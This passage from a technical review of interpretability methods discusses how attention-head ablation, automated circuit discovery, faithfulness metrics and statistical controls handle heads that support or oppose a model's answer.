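They also argue that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine which circuit is correct. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that edge breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

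The equivalent choice on the indirect object task is whether to explain how the model comes to output a name at all, or only how it selects which name. Zero ablation tests the broader explanation and mean ablation the narrower one. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researcher has said which behavior the circuit is supposed to explain.

### Automated discovery and opposing heads

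Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work, so researchers have automated the search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the model's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries replacing each incoming edge with its value on a corrupted prompt. It removes the edge permanently if:

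KL(model, subgraph without the edge) − KL(model, subgraph with the edge) < τ

KL is the average KL divergence between the predictions of the model and the subgraph, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues also tried other removal rules, which treat opposing heads quite differently:

| ACDC removes an edge if | Consequence for an opposing head | Result on the indirect object task |
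|---|---|---|
| The logit difference falls by less than τ | ACDC removes its edges, because removal raises the logit difference | No negative name movers at any threshold |
| KL divergence rises by less than τ | ACDC keeps its edges if they affect the predictions enough | Negative name movers only at a very low threshold |
| The distance from the model's logit difference grows by less than τ | The outcome depends on what ACDC has already removed | Unstable |
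| The logit difference changes by less than τ in either direction | ACDC keeps its edges if the change is large | Matched the known circuit less well than the rules based on KL divergence or a falling logit difference |

Maximising the logit difference can also produce subgraphs that do the task far better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues found some with logit differences above 15, whereas the full model scored 4.11 on the same kind of prompt.

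Matching the model's logit difference, the apparent remedy, can produce the cancellation described above. Suppose the search has already removed the opposing heads in the worked example, so the subgraph scores 5 and the model scores 3. Removing supporting heads now brings the subgraph's score closer to the model's, so the algorithm discards heads it would otherwise have kept. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the edges. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, while the model's was 3.55.

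KL divergence was the most reliable measure overall. With the threshold τ at 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all in the known circuit, but missed both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. With τ at 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges and included both, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that Wang and colleagues had not listed. So the absence of opposing heads from an automatically discovered circuit is weak evidence that the model has none, because the threshold may simply have been too high.

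These comparisons treat the hand-made circuit as correct, but it may not be. Conmy and colleagues give an example from a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The model favours the right variable name by an average logit difference of 0.48, but the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed favoured a wrong name by 1.6 when Conmy and colleagues tested it at the level of individual edges. ACDC found a larger subgraph with a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the model's. Its predictions still differed from the model's by a KL divergence of 0.33, so a similar logit difference doesn't guarantee similar predictions.

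### Rewarding performance or similarity

On the *MIB* benchmark, the best methods for locating circuits were attribution, which estimates each component's importance, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. The benchmark has two metrics, both based on a normalised form of faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a measure of performance on the task, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A circuit that performs no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that performs as well as the model scores 1. A circuit without opposing heads can score more than 1.

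Each method produces a series of circuits of increasing size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so higher values are better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes CPR as a test of whether the circuits include components with a positive effect. CMD tests whether the circuits favor the correct answer as strongly as the model does.

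A small example shows how the metrics can disagree. Suppose that five supporting heads each add 1 to the score and two opposing heads each subtract 1, so the model scores 3. One method adds all the supporting heads first. Another adds the opposing heads in fourth and sixth place. Their circuits score as follows:

| Method | 1 head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
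| Supporting heads first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Opposing heads fourth and sixth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Here CPR is the average of the seven scores divided by 3, and CMD is their average distance from 3, also divided by 3. The method that delays the opposing heads does better on CPR, while the one that includes them earlier does better on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) draws the same distinction, and describes CMD as prioritising components with any strong effect, including a negative one.

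CMD is the better choice for explaining what the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it to evaluate RelP, one of the methods that estimate importance, on circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. But a low CMD doesn't guarantee that a circuit has the right parts. In the example, both methods' three-head circuits match the model perfectly even though they contain only supporting heads. Measuring circuits of many sizes makes such a coincidence less likely to dominate the result, but it could still occur at any one size.

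### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin et al., 2025) classifies heads by how they affect the model in combination. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the gates together by gradient descent to make the correct text as probable as possible. The model's weights stay unchanged.

A gate may be near 1 because the head is useful, or because the head doesn't matter and the gate stayed where it was. To distinguish these cases, Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without a penalty, then continue from there in two separate runs. One run adds a small penalty that pushes the gates towards 1, producing G⁺, and the other adds a small penalty that pushes them towards 0, producing G⁻. The penalties should move the gates on irrelevant heads but have little effect on the gates on heads that matter.

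| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 for irrelevance, 0.10 for facilitation and 0.05 for interference. Facilitating and interfering heads resemble supporting and opposing heads, except that each head's role depends on the gates of all the other heads.

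Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that test syntax, common sense and mathematics. To check the scores, they started from the G⁺ gates and switched heads fully on or off. The correct text became less probable when they switched off facilitating heads and more probable when they switched off interfering ones. Irrelevant heads made almost no difference. This confirms that the scores reflect real effects, at least when the other gates are at their fitted values.

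The roles were much less stable when they repeated the fit with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 for a role in all ten runs, followed by the percentage that did so in at least one:

| Task and role | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, facilitating | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
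| Syntax, interfering | 0.2 / 57.2 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.0 / 56.1 | 0.0 / 59.2 |
| Common sense, facilitating | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Common sense, interfering | 0.0 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 52.4 | 0.0 / 55.7 | 0.6 / 22.2 |
| Mathematics, facilitating | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |
| Mathematics, interfering | 0.4 / 26.0 | 1.3 / 13.8 | 0.1 / 47.2 | 1.0 / 21.2 |

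Almost no head interferes in every run, and many switch between facilitating and interfering from one run to another. On the syntax task in the 1B model, 72.1% of heads facilitate in at least one run and 57.2% interfere in at least one, so at least 29.3% must do both. A head could score highly for both roles in the same run, but Nam and colleagues report that this kind of disagreement between G⁺ and G⁻ is rare.

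Requiring the same role in all ten runs is a strict test, because a head with a 70% chance of facilitating in each independent run would facilitate in all ten only about 3% of the time. So the small percentages don't show that heads lack a typical role. The overlap between facilitation and interference is stronger evidence that a head's role depends on what the other heads are doing.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sub-circuits, each sufficient for the task, with little overlap. On the syntax and common sense tasks, only about a quarter of heads have a facilitation score of at least 0.5, while more than 60% are irrelevant. Redundancy explains why a head might facilitate in one run and be irrelevant in another. If sub-circuits C₁ and C₂ are each sufficient, a run that keeps C₁ doesn't need C₂. Redundancy doesn't explain a change from facilitating to interfering,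 which requires the head's effect to reverse. That could happen if the head writes information that helps the task through some later heads and hurts it through others, and different runs keep different later heads.

These sub-circuits might solve the task with a combination of heads that the intact model never relies on. This is because the method fits the gates to improve performance, not to match the model's own predictions, so like CPR it rewards removing opposing heads. It can also scale a head's output to a fraction of its usual size. The method doesn't identify edges either, so strictly speaking it finds sets of heads rather than circuits.

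A variant of the method tests more directly whether two functions use separate heads. Nam and colleagues looked for gates that preserve a model's ability to do word tasks from an instruction while destroying its ability to infer the same tasks from examples, and vice versa. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the gates preserved learning from examples, accuracy at forming plurals from examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy from instructions fell from 98% to 0%. When the gates preserved the ability to follow instructions, accuracy from examples fell to 0%, but accuracy from instructions also fell, to 21%. The two abilities seem to depend on partly separate heads and to share more heads on some tasks than on others.

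### When several sets have the same effect

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports a related problem in Mamba-2, a language model without attention. Mamba-2 reads text by updating a compressed internal state, and a gate controls how strongly each token changes that state. Its "heads" are groups of channels that share a gate. Because these are not attention heads, the result is an analogy for transformers rather than direct evidence about them.

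Jiang and Zhang studied how the model treats boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. They chose one set of heads, A, because their gates respond specifically to that marker, and another, B, because their activations were the highest. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of 254 heads were in both sets. The table shows how much more the loss rose when they ablated each set than when they ablated random sets of the same size:

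| Model and predicted tokens | A | B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

A negative number means that ablating the set did less damage than ablating random heads. It doesn't mean that ablation improved the model. In every row, ablating at least one set still does more damage than ablating random heads after the shared heads are removed from the set, so the shared heads don't account for the whole effect. But only the last row has a positive effect for both remainders, so it is the clearest case of two separate sets that both matter.

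Jiang and Zhang recommend checking any set of heads found with a single selection method by selecting a second set with a different method, then ablating the heads unique to each set. If both groups matter, neither selection found all the important heads. They also tested four Pythia transformers and found no comparable second set, which is another reason not to assume that attention heads behave the same way.

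The Mamba-2 result concerns heads whose removal does damage, whereas causal head gating looks for heads that are sufficient for a task, so the two involve different kinds of non-uniqueness. If either of two sets is sufficient on its own, removing only one should do little damage. If removing either does a lot of damage, the sets are more likely to be parts of one larger mechanism or to make separate contributions that the model needs. Jiang and Zhang's results fit the second case better, because they didn't show that either set was sufficient without the other.

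Whether alternatives count as one circuit or several depends partly on how "circuit" is defined. In Wang and colleagues' example, C₁ and C₂ are each faithful, but only the two together are complete. A researcher looking for the smallest set that can do the task could correctly report either one, while one accounting for everything the model can use has to report both. Neither answer depends on the heads' effects having the same sign.

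## Controls that a claim about head effects needs

A claim about head effects is unsupported if the ablation effects were measured incorrectly. A programming mistake, an unsuitable metric or a small sample of prompts can make unimportant heads look influential or reverse the sign of a head's measured effect. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang audited a head-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small, and each check changed the conclusion.

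### Whether the code removes a head

The code that Huang audited zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together. An invented layer with two heads and two output numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the metric is the first number minus the second:

| | First number | Second number | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by head 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
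| Written by head 2 | 3 | −1 | +4 |
| Layer's output | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Head 1 removed correctly | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| First number zeroed instead | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Head 1 is an opposing head, because removing it raises the metric from 2 to 4. The faulty method lowers the metric to −3, which makes head 1 look like a strong supporting head.

Huang compared the faulty and correct methods on all 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five heads with the largest effects under one method were in the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001, and the two top fives again had no heads in common.

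Ablating a whole layer would not reveal the mistake, because zeroing every slice after the output matrix has almost the same result as zeroing every head before it. Huang's code instead checks that ablating one head leaves the other heads' values unchanged as they enter the output matrix, and that the model's original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

### Floors and ceilings

Huang tested the heads on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on this task and 0% on a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

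Accuracy can't reveal a supporting head when it starts at 0%, because it can't fall any further. When it starts at 99.5%, an ablation lowers it only by doing enough damage to change the model's answers. Opposing heads are even harder to find at 99.5%, because removing one could correct at most one answer in 200.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It averaged −0.83 on the copying task and −7.44 on arithmetic, so it could rise or fall on both. An average of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44, which leaves a lot of room for improvement even though nearly every copying answer was already right.

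Log-probability cannot rise above zero. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, removing an opposing head can raise the log-probability by at most 0.01, however strongly the head was opposing the answer. The logit difference has no such limit, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can rise because the wrong answer became less likely rather than because the right one became more likely. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming a result than to searching for important heads.

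### Held-out prompts and matched heads

A head can have a large measured effect partly by chance, and choosing the heads with the largest effects favours such overestimates. He et al. measured how much this matters for claims that a small set of heads is enough to carry an answer. When the claim was false by half a percentage point and every candidate set was evaluated on the same prompts, at least one set appeared to meet the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

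The usual remedy is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves, chose the five heads with the largest positive effects on the first half, and measured their effects on the second. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

A stable effect may still be no larger than that of an arbitrary head, so Huang compared the average for the chosen heads with averages for 1,000 random sets of five. A further 1,000 sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set but contained none of the chosen heads. If k of B random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is:

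p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

No random set matched the chosen heads on the copying task, so p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001:

| Model and measurement | Chosen heads | Control mean (5th to 95th percentile) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying, random sets | 0.412 | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, copying, same layers | 0.412 | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.078 |
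| DistilGPT2, copying, random sets | 0.586 | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) | 0.001 |
| DistilGPT2, copying minus arithmetic | 0.492 | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) | 0.001 |

An effect of 0.412 nats means that ablating one of these heads typically cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. This is an average of five separate ablations, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together.

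A single random set would have been an inadequate control in Kadir and Sonntag's *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026). They studied 12 sets of 100 heads in a model that answers questions about images. They forced each set to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and +0.84. Any of the 12 could therefore look better or worse than random heads, depending on which random set it was compared with. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used one random set.

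The number of random sets also limits how low the p-value can be. With 20 sets, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. Kadir and Sonntag used 250 sets for their two strongest candidates, which allowed a corrected value as low as 0.048. These comparisons used a different intervention, which stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. The two candidates did 17 to 19 standard deviations more damage than the average random set.

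Random heads may also be too easy a comparison if the chosen heads write unusually long vectors. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a stricter control, which pairs each of eight chosen heads with a head in the same layer whose output is of similar size. The researchers matched the heads without looking at their ablation effects, then compared the two groups on 256 new prompts and found that ablating the chosen heads did much more damage.

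Random sets are equally useful for testing whether a proposed circuit works on its own. In one experiment in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), keeping only the circuit's heads lowered the model's margin for the right label by 0.28, compared with 0.65 for keeping a random set of about the same size and 0.69 for keeping no heads. In another test, keeping a random set or no heads did no worse than keeping the proposed circuit, so that test gave no evidence for the circuit.

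### Task specificity

The heads that Huang chose may be important for language modelling in general, not just for copying. Subtracting their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying left 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), which implies that about two thirds of the effect also occurred on arithmetic. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, in which the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The chosen heads still had much larger effects on copying than random heads did, but the evidence that they are specific to copying was weaker.

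The chosen heads also suggest general damage. They are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, and include none of the four induction heads from the indirect object circuit, although the task requires completing a repeated pattern. Four of the five are in the first two layers, so removing them could disrupt many tasks. But arithmetic is a poor control, because GPT-2 small can't do it, and a lower log-probability for an answer the model never gives doesn't show that it has lost an ability. A task the model can do without copying would be a better control.

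Huang arranges causal claims in a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

1. The head's activity is correlated with the behaviour.
2. Information about the task can be decoded from the head.
3. Intervening on the head changes the behaviour.
4. The head contributes specifically to this behaviour.
5. The head has a known role in the mechanism.

The GPT-2 results support the third claim but not the fourth. They come from only zero ablation, one split of the prompts into halves, and two models of the same family. DistilGPT2 passed the specificity test, so the failure in GPT-2 small isn't evidence that ablation can never identify task-specific heads.

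Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that even a specific effect can be misleading about what a head contributes. Quirke studied three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, and scored each set of heads by:

selectivity = damage to the target task − largest damage to any other task

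On clock times, zeroing five heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486, so the selectivity, which is the difference between the two drops, was 1.389. The leading head was layer 0, head 0, and restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

Quirke tested whether later layers add or subtract depending on the head's output, and found no sign of a specific signal to add. Copying the output from a prompt that asks for a later time into one that asks for an earlier time raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, as expected if the output contained such a signal. But the log-probability rose by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The copied output had carried over general information about the first prompt.

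Quirke recommends two other controls. One uses a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation, to check whether the effect depends on the answer. The other uses a random vector of the same size, to check whether any large change would have the same effect. None of the eight most promising heads and sets of heads passed the transfer test. They had looked promising because restoring their output at the prompt repaired most of the damage.

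Some heads may still carry an operation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In a check on the method, adding a vector known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, so the test may not be sensitive enough in that case, which is the one that matters most.

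### Why the usual selection misses opposing heads

Choosing the heads with the largest positive effects can include an opposing head only if there are too few supporting heads to fill the list. Huang's five heads all support the right answer because they were chosen this way. Many of the random sets had a negative average, so some heads in GPT-2 small must oppose the right answer, but the study did not investigate those heads. Quirke's selectivity score has the same limitation because it is designed to detect damage.

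Averaging over a mixed set can also hide large effects. Suppose five heads have effects of +0.5, +0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.5. Their average is zero, so they would look no different from random heads, although four of them have larger effects than most heads do. The average of their absolute values is 0.36, but noise makes absolute values positive even for heads with no effect, so this figure needs to be compared with the average absolute value in the random sets.

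It is better to select the heads with the strongest positive and strongest negative effects separately and test each group for an effect in its own direction. A head with no true effect has an even chance of keeping its sign on new prompts, so the same sign on both halves of the data is weak evidence that any one head has a real effect. The effect also has to be large compared with its uncertainty.

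### How many prompts a sign needs

The standard error of an average effect is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Suppose a head has an average effect of −0.05 and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.6. The average is two standard errors from zero when:

0.05 = 2 × 0.6 / √n, so n = (2 × 0.6 / 0.05)² = 576

With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 0.06, and the measured effect would have the wrong sign about one time in five. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect of −0.025 would need 2,304 prompts. He et al. found the same inverse-square relation for claims about which sets of heads are enough to carry an answer.

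If the true effect is −0.05, even a new sample of 576 prompts has only a 50% chance of giving a result at least two standard errors below zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,160 prompts.

Testing many heads also produces false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, six or seven would have estimated effects more than two standard errors from zero by chance. A simple correction for 144 tests raises the threshold from two standard errors to about 3.6, which requires roughly 1,840 prompts for the head in the example. Choosing ten heads first and testing only those on new prompts reduces the number of prompts required to about 1,130.

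The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts built from one template tend to be similar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for clusters of related prompts can more than triple standard errors on popular benchmarks.

Adding prompts from the same templates doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few templates. Suppose a head's true effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the researcher has 15 templates, as Wang and colleagues did. The standard error of the head's average effect across all sentences of this kind can't fall below 0.1 / √15 = 0.026, so an estimated effect of −0.05 would be less than two standard errors from zero however many prompts the researcher added. The researcher would have to write more templates or limit the claim to those 15.

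### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Controls are also necessary for judging whole circuits, because a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into five statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis and asks whether the data are good enough evidence to reject it:

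| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40 to 60% of prompts | One of them does better too often for the two to be equivalent |
| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its normal scores | Components outside the circuit still carry information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | The edge is unnecessary |
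| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | It is more faithful than at least 90% of them |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | It does more damage in over 90% of comparisons |

Rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the circuit in the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality, but in its favour in the tests of sufficiency and partial necessity. A circuit can therefore pass the equivalence or independence test only because the researcher used too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

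Adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the path's edges shows what removing an irrelevant edge does. The absolute change in score is measured on each prompt, so positive and negative effects can't cancel across prompts. Like Wang and colleagues' minimality score, this measure ignores the direction of the effect.

Shi and colleagues tested circuits for equivalence, independence and minimality. Two circuits passed all three tests, and these were known to be correct because their models were compiled from written programs. An induction circuit from a small trained model passed independence and minimality. The indirect object circuit failed all three tests. It outscored GPT-2 small on only 24% of prompts, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

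As Shi and colleagues removed more edges, faithfulness improved at some points and worsened at others. They give the negative name movers as an example of the kind of mechanism responsible. This probably happens because the effects of removing supporting and opposing parts can cancel.

The indirect object circuit passed the sufficiency test, even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The comparison with circuits of that size is weak evidence, since they will often lack an edge the task needs. The circuit also passed the partial necessity test against random circuits of its own size. But replacing the whole model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. That could happen if the remaining components push the model toward the wrong name, because the score would then fall below that of a model with no preference. The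 anomaly disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### A procedure for a set with mixed signs

These checks work best in a fixed order, because a mistake at one stage can invalidate the later ones:

1. **Write down the claim and check the code.** Specify the metric, the prompts and the replacement value, and confirm that the ablation changes only the intended head. If it changes anything else, the results support no claim about heads.
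2. **Measure every head on the first set of prompts.** Select the strongest positive and strongest negative effects separately. At this stage the heads are only candidates.
3. **Measure the candidates again on new prompts.** If a head's effect is clearly different from zero, allowing for shared templates and the number of heads tested, one can say that removing it lowers or raises the metric on prompts of this kind. If not, the sign is unresolved, which is different from showing that the head has no effect.
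4. **Compare each group with many random sets from the same layers.** If the group's effect is more extreme in its own direction, its heads matter more than arbitrary heads. Otherwise the effect may be typical of those layers.
5. **Repeat the measurement on other tasks that the model can do.** A much larger effect on the original task supports a claim of specificity relative to the tasks tested. Similar effects suggest a general function or general damage.
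6. **Separate direct from total effects.** A negative direct effect means that the head writes against the answer. If only the total effect is negative, one can say that the model does better without the head, but the cause lies in later components or normalisation.
7. **Ablate the supporting and opposing groups separately and together, using a logit difference.** If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, the groups contribute independently on that metric, though they may be either rival mechanisms or unrelated parts. If it differs, they interact, directly or through other components.
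8. **Trace the connections with path patching, then test the whole set for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.** If the heads are connected and pass, they can be called one circuit, including the opposing ones. If each group passes as a separate pathway that uses different information to favour a different answer, they can be called rivals. If neither is true, the result is a list of heads that affect the same output.

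He and colleagues show that writing down a claim before testing it is practical even for resource-intensive experiments. They registered 223 claims about small sets of heads in seven language models, each with a predicted range for the number of interventions, and confirmed 220 of them on newly drawn prompts. For 89% of those, the actual number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

Showing that no other heads matter takes many more interventions than showing that some small set of heads is enough to carry an answer. He et al. needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to confirm that a small set was enough, but between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out every pair of heads in a model. A researcher who has tested ten candidates can report which of them oppose the answer, but not that no other heads do.
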